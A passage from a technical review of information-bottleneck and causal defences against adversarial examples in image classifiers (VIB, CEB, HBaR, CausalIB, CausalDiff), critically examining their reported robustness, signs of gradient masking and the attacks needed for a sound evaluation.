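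For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL term is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. This is zero for a feature that is pure noise, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, and about 3.3 bits for one with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Why compression was expected to help

Compression might make a network robust in several ways. If the representation drops irrelevant detail, the attacker has less to manipulate. The noise in VIB also forces the classifier to tolerate small changes in $z$. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, argue that compression also reduces overfitting, because a known bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks as $I(X;Z)$ falls. However, that bound applies to ordinary test images, not attacked ones.

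A more basic problem is that mutual information measures how many bits a representation keeps, regardless of how easily an attacker can flip them. In the earlier example with pixels $A$, $B$ and $D$, the fragile feature, $A$ XOR $B$, and the robust feature, $D$, each keep one bit about the image. The fragile feature gives one bit about the label, while $D$ gives only 0.71 bits because it is wrong 5% of the time. The ideal bottleneck therefore selects $A$ XOR $B$, even though its robust accuracy is 0%.

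Early tests of VIB were also discouraging. Zhai and Zhang compared it with dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training. Under a one-step attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, an ordinary network had 7.9% accuracy, VIB 16.4% and dropout 36.1%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, VIB had 38.7% and dropout 46.5%. Their own method, which estimates mutual information with a second network instead of adding noise, did much better on MNIST but also trailed dropout in that CIFAR-10 test. All their attacks were weak by current standards.

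### A toy problem in which the bottleneck should work

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, built a case that favours compression. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two features:

| Feature | When the label is $+1$ | When the label is $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | uniform between 0 and 10 | uniform between −10 and 0 |
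| $x_2$ | between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise between −1 and 0 | between −1 and 0 in 90% of cases, otherwise between 0 and 1 |

The sign of $x_1$ gives the label exactly, and the sign of $x_2$ gives it 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep one bit, the sign of $x_1$, and discard $x_2$.

That choice would also be robust. Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by 1. The attacker can change the sign of $x_1$ only if $x_1$ was within 1 of zero, so a classifier that uses that sign keeps 90% accuracy. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the sign of $x_2$ drops to 0%, because shifting $x_2$ by 1 away from the correct class always puts it on the wrong side.

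The trained VIB classifier still used $x_2$, and changing that feature fooled it. The test imitated an attack on the weaker feature by drawing points from sparsely populated regions of the data, and no bounded attack was run. The paper suggests several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximate objective and the conflict between its two terms, without settling on one.

VIB's noise may be part of the explanation. If the encoder shrinks $x_1$ so much that the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to a change of 1 in $x_1$, a point at $x_1 = 0.5$ appears to have the wrong sign 31% of the time. For that point, $x_2$ is the better predictor. A noisy representation can therefore benefit from a second feature that an ideal one-bit code wouldn't need.

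Korshunova and colleagues also tried a better-known toy problem, with one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak ones, each a Gaussian with mean 0.3 times the label and standard deviation 1. VIB looked more robust than an ordinary linear classifier when it sampled its representation at random, but not when it used the representation's mean.

It isn't clear that compression should favour the strong feature, although that was the expectation. The average of the 100 weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so as a single bit, its sign is more informative than the strong feature. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.6 makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. Here too, the best one-bit summary of the input is fragile.

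### How CausalIB uses noise as an instrument

Hua and colleagues accept that a plain bottleneck mixes robust and fragile features, and try to separate them with causal inference. Their graph, unlike CausalAdv's, makes style a common cause of the image and the prediction. In a linear version, with $s$ for style, $x$ for the image information and $y$ for the prediction,

$$x = a s + u, \qquad y = w x + b s + v,$$

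where $u$ and $v$ are independent variation. The aim is to learn $w$, the effect of $x$ on $y$, without the contribution of $b s$.

An ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ gives the wrong effect for $x$ because the slope also includes part of the effect of style. If $a = 1$, $w = 1$, $b = 2$, and $s$ and $u$ both have variance 1, the slope is 2, twice the true effect.

An instrumental variable can solve this problem. It is a variable that is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the input. Hua's team uses random noise $r$, which they add to $x$. For two draws $r_i$ and $r_j$ on the same image, the style term is identical and cancels:

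$$y_i - y_j = w\,(x_i - x_j).$$

The ratio of the two differences is $w$, even though nobody has observed $s$.

Hua and colleagues took the idea from CiiV, a method by Tang and colleagues that masks parts of the image instead of adding noise. Tang's team rejected additive noise because its effect on an image is as hard to interpret as the attack itself, and because subtracting two outputs can produce conflicting gradients during training. Hua's team at least partly avoids the first objection by adding the noise to features inside the network, where VIB already samples it.

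Let $f$ be the part of the network after the noise. Each draw gives an estimated slope, and CausalIB penalises differences between the slopes:

$$w_i = \frac{f(z + r_i) - f(z)}{r_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{VIB} + \kappa \sum_{i \ne j} \| w_i - w_j \| .$$

### What the penalty measures

A single feature is enough to test this formula. Take $f(z) = 100z$. Every draw gives a slope of exactly 100, so the penalty is zero, although a change of 0.1 in the feature moves the output by 10. Now take $f(z) = z^2$ at $z = 0$, where the output is locally flat. Draws of $1$ and $-1$ give slopes of $1$ and $-1$, and the penalty is positive. For a smooth function and small noise,

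$$w_i - w_j \approx \tfrac12 f''(z)\,(r_i - r_j).$$

The slope $f'(z)$ cancels, so the formula penalises curvature but allows any amount of linear sensitivity, including the steep linear functions that FGSM attacks exploit. Curvature is still relevant to robustness, and Korshunova and colleagues suggest combining bottlenecks with a curvature penalty.

Real features are vectors, and one can't divide by a vector. Hua and colleagues set the magnitude of $r$ equal to the strength of the noise, so their program may divide by that positive number instead. Draws of $1$ and $-1$ would then give $100z$ "slopes" of $100$ and $-100$, and the penalty would grow with sensitivity. That version would be more useful for robustness, but it would be an ordinary smoothness penalty and no longer an estimate of $w$.

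Both versions limit how the output responds to the features, but an attacker changes the pixels. CausalIB adds its noise in the last layer of the network, after most of the processing. The KL term limits the overall size of the features, but two nearly identical images can still have very different features.

The linear model also shows why the penalty can't detect reliance on style. Since $b s$ cancels from every slope, the slopes agree and the penalty is zero whether $b$ is 0, 2 or 1,000, even though style dominates the prediction when $b$ is 1,000.

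It is also unclear whether the slope describes an effect on the network's prediction or on the true label. If $y$ is the prediction, as in the graph, there is no hidden confounder to remove, because the prediction is a known function of the features. Anyone can find a feature's effect by changing it and running the network again, and adding noise does no more than this. If the network has learned to recognise dogs by grass, changing its grass feature changes the prediction, and the estimated slope includes that effect. If $y$ is the true label, noise inside the network has no effect on it. The instrument therefore measures how features affect the network's prediction, and can't be used to distinguish a cause of the label from a correlate.

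### CausalIB's results

On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues mainly used AlexNet, an early and fairly small convolutional network. All budgets in this table are 8/255:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.93% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
| CiiV | 89.50% | 33.62% | 26.33% |
| CausalIB | 91.76% | 35.89% | 28.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.39% | 61.20% | not reported |

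Adding the causal penalty to VIB raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 10 points and barely reduces clean accuracy. Under PGD, CausalIB is still 25 points less accurate than standard adversarial training. The paper lists this gap as a limitation, along with the linear causal model and the lack of a principled way to choose the weights. It suggests combining CausalIB with adversarial training but does not test the combination.

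The 61.20% is suspiciously high. In the experiments described earlier, much larger networks with standard adversarial training reached at most about 56% under 20 steps of PGD, so the attack here may have been weaker than usual.

The missing AutoAttack baseline is less of a problem because Hua's team also trained a WideResNet-34-10, for which other papers report results. CausalIB reached 34.66% under AutoAttack on this network. Standard adversarial training reached 49.58% in the CausalAdv experiments and 51.52% in Levi and colleagues' experiments, so CausalIB is about 15 to 17 points behind. Plain VIB scored 26.58%, so the causal penalty adds about 8 points.

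CausalIB's advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 92.66% on that network compared with 85% to 87% for adversarial training. This advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, where CausalIB with a ResNet-34 has 52.6% clean accuracy and 22.5% accuracy under a 20-step C&W attack. In the CausalAdv paper, standard adversarial training with a smaller ResNet-18 had 56.0% and 24.0%.

The MNIST results for CausalIB use different perturbation budgets for each attack. Its accuracy is 53.7% under PGD-20 with a budget of 50/255, and 95.1% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack, with a budget of only 8/255. An undefended network keeps 56.0% accuracy in the same AutoAttack test, so the 95.1% is much less impressive than it looks. At the larger budget, adversarial training reaches 69.8%, compared with 53.7% for CausalIB.

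Whether the causal penalty helps on MNIST depends heavily on the compression weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, adding the penalty raises accuracy under PGD from 39.0% to 53.7%. At $\alpha = 0.01$, which Hua and colleagues found best for plain VIB, every version with the penalty scores between 29% and 34%, compared with 41.8% for VIB alone. With no compression, accuracy with the penalty is at most 17%. If the penalty removed fragile features, it should help at both $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

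### Signs of gradient masking

CausalIB's CIFAR-10 results would be a remarkable trade-off if they were reliable, but results this good need a strong evaluation. TRADES with its weight turned down to 0.1 had 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% under 20-step PGD on a ResNet-18. CausalIB on a ResNet-34 has 92.9% and 43.1%, without training on any attacked images.

Hua and colleagues use the usual checklist for gradient masking to argue that their gradients are sound. One of the signs they cite is that black-box attacks do less damage than white-box ones. But the difference is tiny for CausalIB on AlexNet under PGD-20, where accuracy is 36.02% against black-box attacks and 35.89% against white-box attacks, well within the variation between runs. An attacker who knows all the weights should do far better than one who doesn't, so this result is more a warning sign than a reassurance. For VIB under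 FGSM, black-box attacks do more damage, with accuracy at 39.4% against them and 41.9% against white-box attacks.

The random sampling adds to the doubt because, as with the noise-injection defence, an attacker needs to average gradients over several draws. The paper mentions no such averaging for PGD or AutoAttack.

### The re-evaluation by Korshunova and colleagues

Korshunova and colleagues had already tested plain bottlenecks much more thoroughly. They trained VIB on MNIST with a small fully connected network and first attacked it with a single gradient step. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image solid grey, so accuracy should fall to 10%, the rate of random guessing. It stayed above that, so the gradients were evidently a poor guide for the attack.

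They then ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.2 and increased the number of random starts. Robust accuracy fell to zero. At the smaller budget of 0.1, enough random starts made VIB less robust than the same network without a bottleneck.

A budget of 0.2 is 51/255, almost the same as the 50/255 that Hua and colleagues used on MNIST, also with a small fully connected network. Most or all of the 41.8% they reported for VIB is therefore probably due to an attack that stopped too soon. They measured CausalIB's 53.7% with the same attack, and a test with many restarts would show how much of it is real. The lack of such a test is more surprising because they cite Korshunova's paper as a reason for improving on VIB.

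For CIFAR-10, Korshunova's team focused on the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which earlier work had credited with beating adversarial training. CEB replaces VIB's single reference distribution with one for each class:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y \mid z) + e^{-\rho} \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid y)}\Big].$$

The network is now penalized only for information about the image beyond what the label already implies, so it can keep the label without penalty. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger compression.

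Under PGD with 20 steps and one start, some networks trained without any defence were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8%. A much stronger ensemble, made up of two AutoAttack components and a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn, reduced every undefended network to 0%. The CEB networks' accuracy under this ensemble varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%.

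Plots of the loss around test images help explain the difference. For the best CEB network, the cross-entropy was nearly flat around the images, so PGD had little gradient to follow. The bottleneck loss does not penalize mistakes on perturbed images, so the network can place its decision boundary very close to the data without increasing the loss.

The 15.8% might still be genuine robustness. Some CEB networks did clearly better than the undefended ones under the strongest attack, but the team couldn't explain why results varied between seeds and called the evidence for any gain inconclusive. Either way, 15.8% is about 30 points below what adversarial training achieves on networks of similar size.

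### Adding a bottleneck to adversarial training

A bottleneck that fails as a defence might still improve adversarial training. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with HBaR, which uses no random noise. It replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which a program can compute directly from a batch of $n$ images:

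$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H).$$

$K_X$ lists how similar each pair of images is, $K_Z$ does the same for their features, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large if similar images also have similar features. HBaR adds two such terms for every layer $Z_j$ to the adversarial training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \sum_j \Big[\lambda_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)\Big],$$

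where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance compression against information about the label.

Wang and colleagues prove that a low $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ limits how much a perturbation can change the output on average. The theorem assumes two classes, independent Gaussian pixels, and a perturbation budget that shrinks towards zero. As stated, it also applies the same perturbation to every image, so it covers universal perturbations but not PGD, which computes a separate one for each image.

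A companion theorem shows that a low $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ also limits how much the output can vary between images. In the team's experiments without adversarial training, penalizing $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ without rewarding label information reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance.

The HBaR measurements don't support a simple link between compression and robustness. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks, the HSIC between the image and the last layer is 3.45, and accuracy under PGD-20 is 8.6%. With HBaR, the last layer depends more on the image, with an HSIC of 6.07, yet the network looks more robust, with an accuracy of 34.9%. The penalty covers all layers, so compression may have happened in other layers.

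*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) raises a similar doubt. It examines face-recognition networks with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training photographs. One defence, BiDO, penalises the HSIC between images and features much as HBaR does, but at its standard settings the measured HSIC was no lower than in an undefended network. BiDO and two other defences meant to reduce information about the input also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adding a compression term to the loss evidently guarantees neither compression nor robustness. This doesn't prove that compression harms robustness, since most of these defences hardly compressed anything.

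HBaR's results with adversarial training are more reliable than any of the results without adversarial training. The trained network is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and every figure is an average of five runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack without and with HBaR. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
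|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.42% → 44.46% | 47.25% → 47.60% | 20.91% → 21.61% |
| TRADES | 49.38% → 49.43% | 52.71% → 53.53% | 26.91% → 27.46% |
| MART | 47.97% → 48.21% | 45.48% → 46.99% | 25.09% → 25.21% |

HBaR does better in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 points on average. Clean accuracy also rises in seven of them, so HBaR isn't just trading clean accuracy for robustness along the TRADES curve. Wang and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 points. Even at 0.2, a difference above about 0.3 points is unlikely to be chance, and six of the nine differences are larger than that. On MNIST, HBaR adds 5 points to standard adversarial training but only 0.3 to TRADES.

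The gain seems to be real but small, about the same as Wu and colleagues got from label smoothing. The baselines could also be stronger, since small residual networks with standard adversarial training reach 47% to 48% in other papers, above the 44.46% that HBaR reaches here. In the same comparison, the C&W attack lowers accuracy to 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, below the AutoAttack figures. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as C&W, so its figures for this pair are too high. HBaR's gain is 0.6 points under C&W, compared with 1.0 under AutoAttack.

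Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, modified this approach by applying the HSIC terms only to the layers where they help most, usually the last few, and by switching off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that are least related to the label. They report an average gain of 2.66 points across five attacks when they add IB-RAR to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

The five attacks include only one component of the AutoAttack ensemble, FAB, and at least one of the five barely worked. On a ResNet-18, the paper's C&W attack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained baseline only from 75.1% to 74.1%, while PGD lowered it to 45.2%. The gains under FAB vary greatly with the network. Adding IB-RAR to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raises accuracy by 5.2 points on VGG16, an older convolutional design, but by 0.5 points on the ResNet-18.

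The largest gains are over the weakest baselines. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, IB-RAR raises MART's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 12.3% to 23.4%. For the same architecture, budget and number of steps, Wang and colleagues report 29.2% for MART and 26.1% for standard adversarial training, both without a bottleneck.

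## The CausalDiff bottleneck, trained with a diffusion model

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different team from CausalAdv's) stores style separately from content, whereas VIB, CausalIB and HBaR are meant to remove style from a network's features. CausalDiff turns each image into two lists of numbers, a content code that has to predict the label and a style code that doesn't have to. A generative model then has to rebuild the image from both.

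CausalDiff reports 83.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without training on any attacked images. That would be nine points above the top network on RobustBench. A lead that large makes it important to check whether the attack worked.

### Diffusion models and the two codes

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real image $x$, with a strength set by the timestep $t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The prediction error also indicates how probable an image is under the model. Up to a constant and a weighting of the timesteps,

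$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\big\|^2 .$$

In CausalDiff, an encoder computes the content code $\hat c$ and the style code $\hat s$ from the image, and the diffusion network receives both. In each layer, the style code scales the features and the content code shifts them. The more information the codes contain about the image, the better the network can predict the noise.

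### The causal information bottleneck

Writing $\hat C$ and $\hat S$ for the codes as random variables (the paper's own letters are $S$ for content and $Z$ for style), training tries to maximise

$$I(X;\hat C,\hat S) + I(Y;\hat C) - I(\hat C;\hat S) - \lambda\, I(X;\hat C,\hat S).$$

| Term | Effect | What training computes instead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(X;\hat C,\hat S)$ | rewards codes that describe the image | noise prediction error, which gives a lower bound | 1 |
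| $I(Y;\hat C)$ | rewards a content code that predicts the label | cross-entropy, as in VIB | 0.01 |
| $-I(\hat C;\hat S)$ | penalises information that both codes contain | an estimate called CLUB | 0.00001 |
| $-\lambda I(X;\hat C,\hat S)$ | limits the total information in the codes | KL divergence from a fixed normal distribution, as in VIB | 0.01 |

The CLUB estimate keeps the codes apart. A small network $q$ learns to predict the content code from the style code, and the penalty is

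$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\hat c,\hat s)}\big[\log q(\hat c \mid \hat s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\hat c)p(\hat s)}\big[\log q(\hat c \mid \hat s)\big].$$

The first average uses codes from the same image and the second uses codes from different images. If $q$ does better on the matching pairs, the codes share information. CLUB is an upper bound on $I(\hat C;\hat S)$ when $q$ is accurate, but a $q$ that ignores the style code gives a penalty of zero no matter how much information the codes share.

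Zhang and colleagues derive the separation term by expanding $I(X,Y;\hat C,\hat S)$, the information that the codes share with the image and label together. The derivation treats the codes as independent in one place and as dependent in another. If both codes, the image and the label all equal the result of the same fair coin toss, the codes share one bit with the image and label. But the published expansion, which also subtracts $I(X;Y)$, gives $1 + 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$. It gives the right answer only without the separation term. Penalising overlap between the codes is still sensible, but it is an extra design choice.

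The "bottleneck" is also unusual because the objective mostly sorts information into two codes, whereas VIB tries to discard it. The first and last terms measure the same quantity, so they add up to $(1-\lambda)\,I(X;\hat C,\hat S)$, which for a small $\lambda$ still rewards keeping nearly all the information about the image. CausalDiff approximates the two terms with different bounds, so they don't cancel exactly in practice.

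The objective also doesn't fully determine which information goes into which code. If the content code has room, it could store the whole image and leave the style code empty. The two codes would still describe the image and predict the label equally well, and they would share nothing, so every term would be as good as with the intended split. The CausalDiff paper cites a theorem that the data determine the split under mild conditions. Its plots offer some support. Content codes cluster by class, though the clusters for dogs, cats and birds blur together, and style codes don't cluster. An image generated from the content code of a brown horse's head shows a more generic horse.

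### How CausalDiff classifies an image

The diffusion network trains for 1,440 passes through the data on noise prediction alone, then for 560 with the full loss. In a tenth of cases it receives no codes, so the same network can also judge how probable an image is by itself. Classification has three stages:

1. **Purify the input.** Five gradient steps change the pixels to lower the noise prediction error without codes, which makes the image more probable under the model. Each step draws new noise and a random timestep from the 50 least noisy.
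2. **Infer the codes.** Starting from the encoder's output, ten gradient steps adjust both codes so that the diffusion network predicts the noise in the purified image better. Each step uses ten timesteps.
3. **Predict the label** from the content code.

CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card, about 450 times as long as the 0.011 seconds for a WideResNet-70-16, an ordinary large classifier. Most of CausalDiff's time is spent inferring the codes.

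### Reported results

The paper compares CausalDiff with several other defences based on diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced likelihood maximisation, the kind of purification CausalDiff uses, and the robust diffusion classifier (RDC). RDC purifies the image, tests how well a diffusion model predicts the noise when given each class label in turn, such as "cat" or "dog", and chooses the class with the lowest error.

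These are the CIFAR-10 results. The Euclidean attack has a budget of 0.5, and StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, per-pixel attack | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean attack | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| DiffPure | 87.5% | 53.1% | 75.6% | 12.9% |
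| Likelihood maximisation, then a classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| CausalDiff | 90.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 89.8% |

CausalDiff averages 86.4% over the three attacks, compared with 82.4% for RDC and at most 47.9% for these adversarially trained networks. These averages overstate CausalDiff's advantage over adversarial training, because each of those networks trained against one type of perturbation and none against StAdv, which lowers their averages. Against the attack type it trained on, the Euclidean network is only 1.6 points behind CausalDiff.

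The networks are strong baselines. Chen and colleagues, who report the same figures for them, list each as a WideResNet-70-16, the same architecture as CausalDiff's encoder. The networks were trained with generated images, which CausalDiff didn't use for CIFAR-10.

CausalDiff's table gives 8.8% for CausalAdv-T and 24.4% for CausalAdv-M under the per-pixel AutoAttack, but the CausalAdv paper reports 54.1% and 51.6%. The reproduction evidently went wrong, so the table can't show whether CausalDiff improves on the earlier causal method.

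The team says it evaluated 512 randomly chosen images, and the CIFAR-10 percentages are consistent with that sample size. The standard error for a score of 83% is about 1.7 points, and the 1.6-point lead on the Euclidean attack amounts to eight images. The lead over adversarial training on the per-pixel attack is too large for sampling error to explain.

The other datasets were CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs:

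| Test | CausalDiff | Best adversarially trained network | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 65.6% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, per pixel | 56.3% | 42.7% | 53.1% |
| GTSRB, clean | 97.9% | 92.6% | not reported |
| GTSRB, AutoAttack, per pixel | 80.9% | 74.8% | not reported |
| GTSRB, AutoAttack, Euclidean | 80.9% | 80.5% | not reported |
| GTSRB, fog | 86.1% | 78.1% | not reported |

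On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's clean accuracy is 15 points lower than RDC's, while its robust accuracy is three points higher. The fog result is more encouraging, and it doesn't depend on gradient-based attacks. CausalDiff's lead grows from 5.3 points on clean signs to 8.0 in fog.

### Where the robustness comes from

The ablations on CIFAR-10 remove one stage at a time:

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack, per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv |
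|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's codes only | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |
| Purification, then an ordinary classifier | 83.2% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Inferred codes without purification | 91.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Full method | 90.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 89.8% |

The encoder was trained with the full causal loss, but its codes provide no robustness. All of the robustness comes from optimisation at test time. Removing the separation term lowers the accuracy of the version with inferred codes and no purification only slightly, from 69.1% to 65.0%. Restricting purification to the 50 least noisy timesteps seems to matter far more. Purification reaches 74.6% accuracy with that restriction, compared with 53.3% for the team's version of likelihood maximisation, which draws from all timesteps.

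A pilot study on artificial data provides stronger evidence for the separation term. It used 2,000 points generated from random content and style vectors, with labels that depend only on content. At a large budget of 6.4, the model with separate codes kept 71.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 61.4% for the model with a single code. However, the data were constructed to follow the assumed causal graph, and the attack settings are questionable. In a related measurement with a budget of 10, PGD took 100 steps of 0.05, so it could change a value by at most 5, half the budget.

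### What an adequate attack needs

CausalDiff uses randomness and runs an optimisation loop for every image, which breaks two of RobustBench's entry rules and makes gradient masking likely.

Exact gradients through purification take a lot of computation. Each step replaces the image $x$ with $x - \eta\nabla \ell(x)$, where $\ell$ is the noise prediction error and $\eta$ the step size. To measure a pixel's effect on the result, the attacker has to differentiate that gradient again through all five steps, and do the same for the ten steps on the codes. BPDA, the approximation that exposed MeanSparse's weakness, avoids this by treating purification in the backward pass as if it returned the image unchanged.

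That can point the attack in a poor direction. Suppose purification removes 90% of any change in one direction and none in another, and the classifier's gradient in the two directions is $(1, 0.5)$. BPDA pushes mostly in the first direction, where purification removes most of the change. A step of the same Euclidean length along the exact gradient, $(0.1, 0.5)$, shifts the classifier's output 1.6 times as far.

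Zhang and colleagues say they passed gradients through the whole pipeline for white-box attacks, which is the right approach, but they don't explain how they fitted the computation into memory. Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients through only one step of likelihood maximisation because the second derivatives needed too much memory.

The attacker also has to average gradients over many random draws. The CausalDiff paper mentions this averaging only for BPDA, with 20 draws, and not for AutoAttack. A 100-step attack with 20 draws per step requires 2,000 runs of the defence for each image. At the published speed, that takes nearly three hours per image, excluding backward passes, or about a week for 512 images on the team's eight graphics cards. Processing images in batches should reduce this time, so a proper test looks compute-intensive but feasible.

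Some of the reported attacks barely reduced CausalDiff's accuracy. Under BPDA with averaging, it keeps 88.5% accuracy, a loss of nine images out of 512. StAdv changes the classification of two images with the full method and none without purification, although it reduces the adversarially trained networks' accuracy to below 6%. These results could be due to either real robustness or gradients that were useless for the attacks.

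The paper does not test the full pipeline on adversarial examples computed against the encoder alone, where AutoAttack always succeeds. This test would be easy to add, and useful because the search for codes starts from the encoder's output and uses a learning rate of only 0.00001, so it may not move the codes far.

### Re-evaluations of diffusion-based defences

Other diffusion defences have performed poorly under stronger attacks. DiffPure's originally reported result on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that later tests found this to be an overestimate. The original evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead attacked a shortened version of the purifier so that they could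 differentiate through it directly. They used 200 PGD steps and averaged over 20 draws.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients for the full purifier. Their program saves the image after each denoising step and recomputes the step on the way back, which roughly doubles the time but keeps memory use constant. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

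| Defence | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | 74.4%, adjoint method | 46.8%, direct gradients |
| GDMP, Lee and Kim | 75.6%, BPDA | 24.1%, direct gradients |
| ADP, Lee and Kim | 59.5%, AutoAttack | 33.5%, PGD with averaging |
| DiffPure, Du and colleagues | 86.1%, BPDA | 41.8%, exact gradients |
| Purifier with discrete steps, Du and colleagues | 76.5%, BPDA | 35.5%, exact gradients |

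*ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients and many draws, and measured 41% to 46% for DiffPure. The CausalDiff table lists 53.1%, which is higher than all of these results, and Chen and colleagues found 40.6% for what appears to be the same configuration. The CausalDiff team may therefore have tested DiffPure with a weaker attack than was already available.

BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers because it assumes that purification barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares what different purifiers do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter their structure. CausalDiff's 88.5% under BPDA is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

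Randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate as well as to attack. If a defence misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of runs, a single test will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who submits the image ten times will succeed at least once 89% of the time. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and single-run tests. Their low-frequency attack in *TARO* (2026) reduces the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, though it doesn't keep to a per-pixel budget. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adds that averaging over random draws can weaken an attack when different draws call for different perturbations, so it targets the vulnerable draws instead.

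However, counting every failure can make a defence look too weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that only 14.1% of images survived all 100 steps of an attack on a small diffusion purifier without an error. If each image had an independent 2% chance of a random error per step, only 13% would survive even without an attack. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the final attacked images and averaging the classifier's output over 50 new purifications. Another option is to give the attacker the random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses this test to argue that purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and remove little of the perturbation.

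None of these results is for CausalDiff, and nobody else seems to have published an attack on it. The results for DiffPure may not carry over, because likelihood maximisation works differently and its gradients are less random. Chen and colleagues found that RDC with one purification step was almost equally robust to exact gradients (69.5%) and BPDA (69.9%), but CausalDiff takes five such steps and then ten more on the codes. When Lee and Kim switched from AutoAttack to PGD with averaged gradients, DiffPure lost 17 points and ADP lost 26. CausalDiff leads the adversarially trained network by 12 points under AutoAttack, so a drop of either size would put it behind adversarial training.

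## Whether the style term itself produces the gain

Unlike CausalDiff's lead, some of the smaller gains from causal losses were measured on ordinary classifiers, where AutoAttack is fairly reliable. CausalAdv and HICAT each gain 1.6 to 2.0 points over their own baselines, and both attribute the gains to handling style. A higher score can't establish that, because a loss can help for reasons unrelated to style.

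Style explains a gain only if two conditions hold. The quantity that the loss treats as style has to change when lighting, background or some other real aspect of style changes, and a loss of the same form without the causal content has to do worse. CausalAdv looks weak on the first condition, because Ness and colleagues could recover almost nothing of an image from the method's style estimate. HICAT looks better, because more accurate object masks made it more robust. There is little evidence on the second condition for either method. The published ablations mostly remove terms, which can show that a term helps but not why.

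### The case for plain regularisation

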